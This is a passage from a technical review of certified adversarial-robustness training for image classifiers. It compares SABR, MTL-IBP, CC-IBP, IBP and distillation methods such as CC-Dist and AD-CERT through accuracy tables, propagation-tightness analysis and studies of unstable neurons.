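The three expressive losses are nearly tied on both benchmarks. IBP-R is about 2.5 points behind in certified accuracy at 2/255, but its interval overlaps with theirs on TinyImageNet. The best values of α on TinyImageNet are tiny, so a loss that adds to adversarial training only a term that encourages verifiability slightly can do almost as well. At 8/255, where the best α is about 0.5, De Palma left IBP-R out of this comparison because its trade-offs are significantly worse.

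Kaulen and colleagues also searched for CC-IBP and Exp-IBP networks on CIFAR-10, but verified these only with incomplete methods. At 2/255, CC-IBP was close to MTL-IBP, doing better at high standard accuracy and worse at high certified accuracy, and Exp-IBP was slightly behind. At 8/255, the three were roughly equal, with MTL-IBP marginally ahead. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the choice of formula makes little difference after tuning.

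### Three values for SABR on TinyImageNet

SABR's results on TinyImageNet show how much a comparison depends on the settings the researchers try. Box sizes are given as fractions of the full radius, and standard accuracy is listed before certified accuracy.

| Study | SABR box size | SABR (%) | MTL-IBP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, 2025 | 0.4 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| De Palma and colleagues, 2024 version | 0.01 | 38.68 / 25.85 | 37.56 / 26.09 |
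| Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | 0.002 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

CTBENCH came after the re-tuning by De Palma and colleagues, but its figure for SABR is almost five points lower, probably because of its tuning rule. Mao and colleagues started from the published box size of 0.4, increased it in steps of 0.1 when too many images remained uncertified, and never decreased it. They therefore didn't try the much smaller boxes that work well on this dataset. By contrast, the three values of α they tried for MTL-IBP were all 0.05 or less.

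In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP leads SABR by 6.8 points in certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. In the other two studies, the lead is only 0.2 and 1.8 points, and SABR has the higher standard accuracy in both. CTBENCH is a careful study that set out to correct under-tuning, but it still under-tuned SABR, so its results alone overstate the advantage of MTL-IBP.

The 2026 search was also limited, because it allowed no box size or α below 0.001. The MTL-IBP networks on the TinyImageNet front have α at about that limit, and two of the three listed SABR networks are also at about the limit. Smaller values might give still better results. The remaining gap of 1.8 points is larger than the noise between runs, but it could come from the formula, the 0.001 limit or the search itself. In De Palma's repeated runs, the two losses differed by less than 0.1 points.

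### Large radii: κ returns

At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the merged front. SABR and MTL-IBP do better at high certified accuracy, and IBP and CROWN-IBP do better at high standard accuracy. One IBP network reaches 62.20% standard accuracy with 28.33% certified accuracy, whereas the highest standard accuracy on the MTL-IBP front is 58.82%.

IBP owes this result to κ. Shi and colleagues had dropped κ, and with it the ordinary loss, when they shortened training, and later comparisons mostly used their version. The search brought it back, and κ turned out to be one of the most important settings for IBP on every benchmark. If the listed end value is a fraction of the starting value, as in the search procedure, three IBP networks on the front have these final weights on the ordinary loss:

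| Final κ | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| 0.50 | 56.87 | 32.83 |
| 0.72 | 62.20 | 28.33 |

Other settings differ between these networks, and the first was trained with a radius about 1.5 times as large as the others. Still, κ appears to play the same role in IBP as α does in MTL-IBP.

This mixture is competitive with SABR and MTL-IBP over much of the range at this radius, although it is not an expressive loss and uses no attack. MTL-IBP keeps a small advantage at high certified accuracy. One of its networks has 54.18% standard and 35.27% certified accuracy, while a comparable IBP network has 52.59% and 35.09%. The difference in standard accuracy is 1.6 points, compared with almost six in CTBENCH, so most of MTL-IBP's apparent lead there came from a poorly tuned baseline.

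The results on MNIST at ε = 0.3 are similar. IBP reached 98.52% standard and 94.00% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy was slightly higher than that of SABR or MTL-IBP in the same study, though the differences are within the noise.

The comparison at 8/255 favours IBP in one respect. The search could adjust κ for IBP and CROWN-IBP but not for SABR or MTL-IBP, and it kept both α and the box size at or below 0.5. Two of the three listed MTL-IBP networks have α at or near this limit. A version of MTL-IBP with both κ and the full range of α, which was not tested here, would include the IBP mixture as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could not do worse than IBP.

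The hypothesis of De Palma and colleagues therefore has much weaker support at large radii. The adversarial end of the range adds several points of certified accuracy at 2/255 but little at 8/255. Their own ablation also showed a small effect at 8/255, where removing the attack from CC-IBP lowered certified accuracy by only two points.

### One coefficient among many

Kaulen and colleagues used fANOVA to estimate how much each setting matters. This method fits a model that predicts accuracy from the settings, then calculates what share of the variation in the predictions comes from each setting, averaging over all values of the others.

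For SABR, the box size and the training and attack radii mattered, just as α and the radii did for MTL-IBP. The number of attack steps also mattered for SABR. CROWN-IBP worked better with its tighter CROWN-IBP bound at a radius of 2/255 and with the IBP bound at 8/255, as Zhang and colleagues had found in 2019.

The MTL-IBP network with 79.87% and 64.54% at 2/255 uses α = 0.002, half the value De Palma and colleagues used. It scales the training radius by 1.17 and the attack radius by 2.28, and it trains on the ordinary loss for the first five epochs instead of one. It also uses the RAdam optimiser, whereas earlier studies all used Adam.

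Kaulen and colleagues took the MTL-IBP settings of De Palma and colleagues and changed only α, trying 20 values between one millionth and 1. They compared the resulting networks with the front from their full search, using CROWN for verification. Varying α did about as well as the full search at 8/255, but the full search found better networks at the smaller radius, 2/255. Varying α alone therefore covers a useful range of trade-offs if the other settings are already good.

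The best known trade-offs at small radii also depend on changes such as a longer warm-up, which the definition of an expressive loss does not cover, and the enlarged attack radius, which can violate the definition's conditions.

### How much test-set tuning inflates the results

Both studies tuned on the test images, as is usual. Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by repeating their search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, the front tuned on these held-out images lay entirely below the front tuned on test images for all four methods. At 8/255, most of it did. They concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance on new images.

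Some of this gap may come from having less training data, since the held-out images were taken from the training set and the final networks may not have trained on them. The inflation was also much smaller when De Palma and colleagues tuned CC-IBP on held-out images, but they chose among only five values of α, and a search over 300 networks has many more opportunities to pick one that scored well by chance.

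Random variation in training adds to the problem, because the search trained each combination of settings only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on the 2/255 front with three seeds, some combinations did worse on average than others and would no longer have been on the front. The published fronts therefore somewhat overstate absolute accuracy. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because every method had the same number of trials and the large gaps at small radii are far too big to come from this kind of variation.

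### The best current figures

The table lists the highest certified accuracy achieved on each benchmark without extra training data, among the studies discussed here. Two of the methods, AD-CERT and CC-Dist, train a network partly to imitate an adversarially trained teacher network. Both still combine attacks with IBP bounds.

| Setting | Method | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
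| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP with κ | 98.52 | 94.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ReLU networks only | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.75 | 30.67 |
| ImageNet (64 × 64), 1/255 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 28.62 | 14.12 |

Four years after its introduction, SortNet still leads the best ReLU network by 4.6 points at 8/255. In De Palma's repeated runs on downscaled ImageNet, plain CC-IBP reached 26.41% standard and 13.56% certified accuracy, both higher than the original Exp-IBP network's. Exp-IBP's early lead on this dataset therefore probably came from tuning.

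Relying on baseline results copied from earlier papers remains a problem. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which introduced AD-CERT in June 2026, reports the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on every benchmark it covers, but it takes its MTL-IBP figures from CTBENCH. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 28.19%, which is higher than the 27.73% CTBENCH reports for MTL-IBP but 2.5 points lower than MTL-IBP's result after the search by Kaulen and colleagues.

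The same paper includes a re-run of CC-Dist in the CTBENCH code. At 2/255, the re-run reached 59.80% certified accuracy, compared with the 64.60% De Palma had reported with the same α and ℓ1 penalty. According to the paper, the main remaining difference is the teacher network, and more tuning could narrow the gap. This 4.8-point gap is several times larger than any difference between SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP at this radius when all three are well tuned.

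## Measurements inside the trained networks

After careful tuning, SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP certify almost the same share of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, although their formulas differ. The weight on the interval bound is often 1% or less. To see how such a small weight affects a network, researchers have measured how loose the interval bounds are after training, how many neurons switch on or off inside the box, and which images the networks fail on.

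### One network, three verifiers

The table gives the certified accuracy, in percent, of the networks that De Palma and colleagues trained, under each of their three verifiers:

| Setting | Loss | IBP | CROWN or IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.00 | 52.37 | 63.78 |
| | MTL-IBP | 0.00 | 51.35 | 63.24 |
| | Exp-IBP | 0.00 | 47.87 | 61.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 34.02 | 34.02 | 35.27 |
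| | MTL-IBP | 34.64 | 34.64 | 35.44 |
| | Exp-IBP | 33.88 | 33.88 | 35.04 |

At 8/255, where α is 0.5, interval bounds (IBP) account for nearly all of the certified accuracy. CROWN adds nothing, and branch and bound adds about one percentage point. At 2/255, IBP certifies no images, even though training included the IBP loss. That loss still had a large effect despite its small weight. CROWN certifies about half of the images and branch and bound over 60%, whereas branch and bound certified none of the ten images that Mao and colleagues tried on a network trained with PGD alone.

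CTBENCH shows the same pattern across six methods at 2/255:

| Training | IBP (%) | CROWN-IBP (%) | Branch and bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

The ranking by IBP is the reverse of the ranking by branch and bound. The middle column uses CROWN-IBP, which is looser than full CROWN, so it isn't comparable with De Palma and colleagues' CROWN figures.

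### Propagation tightness

Interval bounds are loose because some neurons switch on or off inside the box and because IBP doesn't account for cancellation between paths through the network. The second problem arises even when no neuron switches, and *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* introduced a way to measure it.

In the two-input network from the background section, both hidden neurons stay on throughout the box centred at (0.5, −0.5) with radius 0.2, so the margin there is $-x_1 + 3x_2 + 4.25$. The coefficient of $x_1$ is −1 because the first neuron contributes +1 and the second −2. IBP adds the absolute values of these contributions and gets 3. For $x_2$ the contributions are +1 and +2, which have the same sign, so IBP gets the correct value of 3. The true half-width of the margin's range is (1 + 3) × 0.2 = 0.8, while IBP computes (3 + 3) × 0.2 = 1.2.

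The ratio of the two, here 2/3, is the propagation tightness. For a network with one hidden layer it is

$$\tau = \frac{|W_2 D W_1|\,\mathbf{1}}{|W_2|\,D\,|W_1|\,\mathbf{1}},$$

where $D$ keeps the neurons that are on at the given input and removes the others, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and the division is done separately for each output. Deeper networks have one such factor per layer. The numerator multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so opposite signs can cancel, and the denominator takes absolute values first. A tightness of 1 means that IBP gives the best possible interval, and a value near 0 means that it gives a far wider one. Doubling all the weights in a layer widens the intervals but doesn't change the ratio.

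This calculation is exact only for boxes so small that no neuron switches. At (0, 0), only the first hidden neuron is on, so the local tightness is 1. Over a box of radius 1, the second neuron switches on in places, and the actual tightness is 5/6. The paper compares the approximation with exact values on a three-layer network, where they can be computed. On MNIST, the average relative error was at most 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05 and 2.2% at twice that radius. On CIFAR-10, the local measure overestimated the tightness of an IBP-trained network by about 1.2%.

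### What exact interval bounds require of the weights

In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact on every box only if no two paths from the same input to the same output have opposite signs. Networks without negative weights meet this condition, as do some networks with negative weights.

The condition is very restrictive. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the scores for both "cat" and "dog", while brightening a second pixel raises "cat" and lowers "dog". A network with exact interval bounds and no zero weights cannot represent this. Four paths connect the two pixels to the two classes through any given hidden neuron. The product of the four path weights is positive because each of the four underlying weights appears in it twice. If all paths agree in sign with the total effect, the product of the four total effects must be positive too, but here it is negative because only one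 effect is negative. With $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs can therefore be chosen freely, which is 19 out of 100 for $d = 10$.

Untrained networks are far from meeting this condition. With random Gaussian weights, tightness shrinks with the inverse square root of the width and exponentially with depth. Two linear layers with 500 hidden neurons between them have a tightness of about 0.056. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues keeps the intervals from growing, but it does so by rescaling the weights, which leaves the ratio unchanged, so any increase in tightness has to come from training.

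The paper proves that in deep linear networks, under certain conditions, a small gradient step that reduces the gap between the IBP loss and the ordinary loss does not, to first order, lower tightness. The conditions are strong. For instance, tightness must be the same for every input-output pair, and changes in the weights must have a much smaller relative effect on the true widths than on the IBP widths. The MTL-IBP loss can be written as $A + \alpha(U - A)$, where $A$ is the adversarial loss and $U$ is the IBP loss, so α weights a similar gap, with the adversarial loss in place of the ordinary one. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but it makes it plausible that tightness should rise with α.

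### Tightness and certified accuracy

The same paper compared five training methods on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10. The certified accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications:

| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 (%) | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | – | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
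| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

At 2/255, the best network has a tightness of 0.033, about 30 times the value for PGD but a small fraction of the value for IBP. At 8/255, the two best networks have tightness values close to the maximum of 1.

Mao and colleagues repeated the comparison with the larger CNN7 networks of CTBENCH. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell consistently as tightness rose, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At the large radii the relationship was unclear. Networks with similar tightness differed considerably in certified accuracy, and the least tight network was not always the best.

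The negative relationship at small radii holds among methods that already do something to make verification easier. It doesn't extend to PGD, which gives the lowest tightness of all and trains networks that are practically impossible to certify. The useful amount of tightness at small radii seems to be low, but higher than adversarial training alone provides.

SABR allows a more direct test because its box size can change while everything else stays fixed. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, shrinking the box to 0.4 of the full radius raised both accuracies, while tightness fell below 0.5. Tightness depended mainly on the absolute size of the box that IBP propagates, and much less on the radius for which the network was meant to be robust. STAPS showed a similar but weaker effect as PGD was used for more layers and IBP for fewer.

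### Neurons that switch inside the box

Branch and bound must handle the other source of looseness, the unstable neurons. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a ReLU network with $U$ unstable neurons can have up to $2^U$ on-off patterns, and the worst-case running time grows at the same rate. Having ten fewer unstable neurons reduces the worst case by a factor of 1,024. If there are none, the network is linear over the box and CROWN's bounds are exact.

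Counting the unstable neurons exactly is itself intractable. Mao and colleagues therefore sampled 50 points in each box and counted the neurons that switched, which gives a lower limit. IBP gives an upper limit, because a neuron whose interval doesn't contain zero cannot switch. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the results were:

| Training | Switched in the sample (%) | Possibly unstable according to IBP (%) |
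|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 |

For the MTL-IBP network, interval bounds certify only 0.62% of the images, yet they prove that at least 96.58% of the neurons are stable, meaning that they never switch. The network is thus close to linear over a typical box. IBP probably fails on it mainly because it ignores cancellation, which linear relaxations account for at every stable neuron. This would explain how branch and bound can handle a network on which IBP certifies almost nothing.

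CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10, so if 1.53% are unstable, that leaves roughly 3,500 neurons, too many to check every combination of active and inactive states. Branch and bound succeeds because it can usually finish a proof after splitting on a few of them. MTL-IBP has the most unstable neurons of the six methods and also the highest certified accuracy, so having fewer is not better in itself.

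Adversarial training also reduces the number of unstable neurons compared with ordinary training, but certified training reduces it further. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, an adversarial training method somewhat stronger than PGD. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) tested how often a single stored region of hidden-layer values could cover several verification problems when perturbations alter only some of the pixels. This worked less often for networks with ordinary or PGD training than for networks trained with methods such as SABR and TAPS, though the rates varied a lot between layers and datasets.

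Having few unstable neurons should also help attacks. When the network is nearly linear within the box, the gradient at one point is a better guide to the rest of the box, so a single step may be enough. Mao and colleagues link this to the success of weak attacks in certified training. When De Palma and colleagues replaced eight-step PGD with a single step, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP each lost less than a percentage point of certified accuracy at 2/255 and gained slightly at 8/255.

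### Active neurons

IBP training tends to switch neurons off, and Shi and colleagues warned that this wastes capacity. If so, the newer methods might do better because they keep more neurons on. Mao and colleagues tested this by measuring the share of neurons that are on for the unperturbed image. After ordinary training, that share is 43% on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP did, but had higher standard and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, they kept more neurons on than IBP. Mao and colleagues suggest that good methods keep neurons on when the task needs them, but on CIFAR-10 none of the certified training methods did this at the larger radius. The number of active neurons is therefore unlikely to explain why the expressive losses perform alike.

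### Failures on the same images

Mao and colleagues also counted how many of the six methods certified each test image. For comparison, they calculated the counts to expect if the methods failed independently of one another. Each dataset has 10,000 test images:

| Setting | No method certifies: observed | Expected | All six certify: observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
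| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

The overlap is far greater than chance, but some excess is expected because some images are harder than others. Much of the overlap remains when the architecture changes. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a five-layer MTL-IBP network failed to certify 746 images and a seven-layer one failed to certify 610. They had 516 failures in common, compared with the 46 expected if failures were independent. Mao and colleagues conclude that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty.

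The methods also differ in which images they certify, even though their totals are similar. At 2/255, at least one of the six methods certifies 7,650 images, about 1,200 more than the best single method. Part of this difference may be random, since two runs of the same method would also disagree on some images. Mao and colleagues do not report how much two such runs disagree, so it is unclear from these counts whether SABR and MTL-IBP are more alike than two runs of MTL-IBP.

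### A possible reason why different mixtures perform alike

These measurements suggest an explanation. The adversarial part of the loss provides most of the robustness, and the interval part makes the proof feasible by keeping most neurons stable. With branch and bound, a small contribution from the interval part is enough at small radii, and a larger one reduces accuracy. Tuning α adjusts the total contribution, so CC-IBP, MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and SABR can all provide this small amount, although their formulas distribute it differently across images.

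The explanation also fits the results at radius 8/255. Branch and bound adds little there, so the network needs tight interval bounds whatever the loss. The best networks then resemble IBP-trained ones, which would explain why well-tuned IBP performs almost as well as the expressive losses.

In CTBENCH, however, SABR and MTL-IBP differ by only 0.8 points under branch and bound at 2/255, even though IBP certifies 12.12% of the images for one and 0.62% for the other. A fairly wide range of looseness in the IBP bounds seems to work about equally well.

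The evidence for this mechanism is mostly correlational. The tightness comparisons cover a handful of methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, often with networks of three or four layers, and they include neither CC-IBP nor Exp-IBP. Even in the SABR experiment, a smaller box changes the tightness, the number of unstable neurons and the direction of the gradient all at once. Similarly, when a fully connected MNIST network became four times as wide, tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803 and certified accuracy rose from 67.71% to 79.89%, but the wider network also had more capacity.

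Penalties on unstable neurons come closest to a direct intervention. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Xiao and colleagues, who added such a penalty to adversarial training. The penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons and made exact verification considerably faster. This supports the link between stable neurons and easier proofs, but doesn't show that it explains the similar results of the expressive losses. To test that, one would hold α fixed, vary the number of unstable neurons with a separate penalty, and check whether certified accuracy changes with the neuron count or the loss formula.

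## The same interpolation in other training objectives

CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP all interpolate between two classification losses. The construction works for any quantity that an attack bounds from below and interval arithmetic bounds from above, so researchers have reused it in other training objectives. The main example is distillation, where one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Expressive losses have also helped to train networks to resist attacks when no proof of robustness is required.

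### Imitating a robust teacher's features

Adversarially trained networks have higher standard accuracy than certifiable ones, which suggests that they learn better internal representations. De Palma tried to transfer some of that advantage to certifiable networks with CC-Dist, which adds a term to the CC-IBP loss. The term pulls the student's features (the values that enter its last layer) towards those of an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture.

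Let $h(x')$ be the student's features at an input $x'$, and let $t$ be the teacher's features for the unperturbed image. The worst-case feature distance is

$$R^* = \max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} \|h(x') - t\|^2.$$

Computing it exactly is intractable, as with the worst-case loss. The attacked point lies in the box, so the distance there is a lower bound:

$$R_A = \|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - t\|^2 \le R^*.$$

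This holds even though the attack searches for a high classification loss and not for a large distance. For the upper bound, IBP gives limits $\underline{h}_i$ and $\overline{h}_i$ on each feature. The squared distance from a fixed number to a point in an interval is largest at one of the interval's ends, so

$$R_U = \sum_i \max\big\{(\underline{h}_i - t_i)^2,\; (\overline{h}_i - t_i)^2\big\} \ge R^*.$$

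CC-Dist moves between the two by shrinking every interval towards the attacked feature:

$$\underline{h}_i^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,h_i(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline{h}_i, \qquad \overline{h}_i^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,h_i(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\overline{h}_i.$$

Putting these limits into the formula for $R_U$ gives $R_\alpha$, which De Palma proves meets the three conditions for an expressive loss. $R_\alpha$ equals $R_A$ at α = 0, where each interval is a single point, and $R_U$ at α = 1, where each is the full IBP interval. The attacked feature always lies between the IBP limits, so the intervals only widen as α grows, and the maximum over each cannot decrease. $R_\alpha$ is continuous in α because its formula contains only averages, squares, maxima and sums.

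The full training loss is the CC-IBP loss plus $\beta R_\alpha$, with the same α in both terms and β set to 5 divided by the number of features. Because the last layer is linear, interval arithmetic on the shrunken feature intervals gives exactly the averaged margins that CC-IBP uses.

In the two-input network, for example, the features are the outputs of the two hidden neurons. They are 1 and 3 at the worst corner, while IBP gives [0, 3] for both. At α = 0.1 the intervals shrink to [0.9, 1.2] and [2.7, 3]. The lowest margin within these intervals is 0.9 − 3 + 2.25 = 0.15, the same as CC-IBP's average, 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75. If the teacher's features are 1 and 0, then $R_\alpha$ is 0.2² + 3² = 9.04, between $R_A = 9$ and $R_U = 13$.

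### What the teacher adds

De Palma also designed feature terms for SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R, and trained every baseline in the same code with β = 0. The table gives means over six runs for CC-IBP and four for the others:

| Setting | Method | Standard accuracy, without → with teacher (%) | Certified accuracy, without → with teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 → 81.59 | 63.51 → 64.43 |
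| | SABR | 79.38 → 81.22 | 63.54 → 64.33 |
| | MTL-IBP | 79.87 → 81.69 | 63.21 → 64.09 |
| | IBP-R | 79.55 → 80.96 | 60.84 → 61.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13 → 55.18 | 34.89 → 35.05 |
| | SABR | 52.34 → 53.14 | 35.16 → 35.11 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.22 → 54.86 | 35.06 → 34.95 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31 → 43.86 | 26.45 → 27.61 |
| | SABR | 41.13 → 43.92 | 26.46 → 27.31 |
| | MTL-IBP | 41.20 → 43.85 | 26.37 → 27.26 |
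| | IBP-R | 41.10 → 44.19 | 25.95 → 27.02 |
| ImageNet (64 × 64), 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41 → 28.62 | 13.56 → 14.12 |

At the small radii, the teacher raises standard accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 points and certified accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points. For CC-IBP and MTL-IBP at these radii, the 95% intervals with and without a teacher do not overlap on either measure. At 8/255, certified accuracy hardly changes. However, CC-Dist got some extra tuning, since De Palma tried several teachers and kept the one that produced the best student.

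The IBP-R rows matter most for the hypothesis about expressivity. IBP-R is not an expressive loss, and its feature term uses only the attacked distance $R_A$, with no interpolation. It still gains about as much from a teacher as the other three, so such a gain cannot show that expressivity caused the original results.

The teacher's robustness matters. At 2/255, when De Palma replaced the adversarially trained teacher with an ordinary one, standard accuracy stayed at about 81.5%, but certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below CC-IBP without a teacher. A more accurate teacher does not always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, an 18-layer residual teacher with 50.90% standard accuracy produced a worse student than a CNN7 teacher with 47.18%. The residual teacher had trained for only 30 epochs and the CNN7 teacher for 100.

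The students are far easier to verify than their teachers. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, branch and bound certified 64.4% for the student and 1.2% for the teacher. On TinyImageNet, it certified 32.6% and 17.4%, respectively. Adversarially trained networks on TinyImageNet are evidently easier to verify than the result of zero out of ten images in CTBENCH suggested, at least with the ℓ1 penalty that De Palma used.

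### Does the feature term need the whole range?

De Palma also trained versions of CC-Dist with the feature term fixed at one end of the range. Each table entry comes from a single run and gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. At 8/255, De Palma lists two networks for each fixed version, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Feature term added to CC-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (%) |
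|---|---|---|
| None | 79.51 / 63.50 | 54.46 / 35.42 |
| Interpolated, with CC-IBP's α | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 |
| Attacked point only ($R_A$) | 81.74 / 64.22 | 54.65 / 35.46 |
| Interval bound only ($R_U$) | 79.84 / 63.93 | 54.87 / 35.55 |
| Unperturbed image only | 81.52 / 64.50 | 54.71 / 35.13 |

At 2/255, the attacked distance and the plain distance on unperturbed images both do about as well as the interpolated term. The interval bound does clearly worse, even with a β 10,000 times smaller. At 8/255, the differences are too small to judge from single runs. De Palma prefers the interpolated term because it works at both radii without having to choose between the two ends. That is a practical advantage, but interpolating between them adds little accuracy here.

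This comparison is close to the control experiment that the original losses lack, because it tests a term that has the range against versions that don't, in the same code. However, it covers only the feature term. Every row used CC-IBP with its usual α for classification, so training could still balance the attack and the bound there.

### Distilling class probabilities

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* puts the teacher at the lower end of the range instead of adding a separate term. Its method, AD-CERT, starts from MTL-IBP and replaces the adversarial loss:

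$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,\ell(\underline{z}).$$

$P_t(x)$ contains the teacher's class probabilities for the unperturbed image, and $P_s(x_{\text{adv}})$ contains the student's for the attacked image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Up to a constant, this divergence equals the adversarial loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label.

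The change gives the student a finite target margin. Ordinary cross-entropy always falls as the margin grows, so training never stops pushing the margin up. If there are two classes and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 90%, the KL term is smallest at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2, and rises if the margin grows further.

The KL term at the lower end of AD-CERT's interpolation is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT is not an expressive loss. Suppose the teacher gives two classes 50% each, while the student gives the correct class 99% even at the worst point of the box. The worst-case loss is 0.01, but the KL term is 1.61. If the interval bound is tight, raising α then lowers the AD-CERT loss.

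Yet α behaves much as it does in the expressive losses. On TinyImageNet, across eight values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05, standard accuracy rose as α fell, while certified accuracy first rose and then dropped sharply. This trade-off apparently doesn't require a strict lower bound. It may be enough that one end of the interpolation trains for resistance to attacks and the other for tight bounds.

On TinyImageNet, the best AD-CERT network reached 40.06% standard and 28.19% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT's mean certified accuracy over three runs was 35.78%, compared with 35.05% for MTL-IBP in the same code. In a single run at this radius, replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one lowered certified accuracy by only half a point, to 35.37%. This is still above CC-IBP's 34.80%, so part of the gain may come from the softer labels rather than the teacher's robustness.

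The same paper compares AD-CERT with CC-Dist using Mao and colleagues' code, with the same teacher for both methods in each setting. On average over the two CIFAR-10 radii and TinyImageNet, CC-Dist's standard accuracy was 1.69 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its certified accuracy was 3.52 points lower. The paper suggests that tying distillation closely to the formal definition of expressivity may not make networks easier to certify.

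That inference is weak, because both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet, those settings doubled the attack radius and gave 30% of the weight to the ordinary loss. De Palma's recipe does neither and reached 27.61% certified accuracy, compared with 23.57% in the re-run. That four-point gap is about as large as AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist in that setting.

De Palma had also tried distilling outputs, which gave 63.65% certified accuracy at 2/255, lower than the 64.60% from distilling features. But that version compared the teacher with CC-IBP's averaged margins, which already contain the interval bounds, and also kept the correct labels. AD-CERT applies the teacher only to the attacked output, so the two results do not contradict each other.

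### Against the re-tuned baselines

CC-Dist improves on its own baselines, but the 2026 search in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* found better networks without a teacher. At 2/255, one SABR network has 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy, nearly the same as CC-Dist. AD-CERT's certified accuracy at this radius is half a point higher than that of the best MTL-IBP network from the search, but results vary by about that much between runs. On TinyImageNet, a SABR network with 40.61% standard and 28.86% certified accuracy beats AD-CERT on both measures.

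The strongest evidence for an advance is CC-Dist's result on TinyImageNet at high standard accuracy. The most accurate SABR network from the search has 42.27% standard and 23.13% certified accuracy, and CC-Dist exceeds these by 1.6 and 4.5 points respectively. Users who care most about certified accuracy would still choose MTL-IBP, which has a certified accuracy of 30.67%.

This comparison probably understates what a teacher can do. Tuning was far more thorough in the search, while De Palma reused the published α on CIFAR-10 and the AD-CERT paper describes its tuning as minimal. The distilled networks also had less verification time. The limits were 600 seconds per image in OVAL for CC-Dist and 400 seconds of branch and bound in αβ-CROWN for AD-CERT, compared with 1,000 seconds in the search. All three groups chose settings on the test images. Someone would have to run the full search with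 a teacher to find out whether distillation moves the Pareto front.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Many users want a network that resists attacks but don't need a proof of its robustness. Adversarial training with PGD works well for them, but each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass. Single-step attacks such as FGSM need much less computation, but training on them risks catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero, sometimes within a few epochs.

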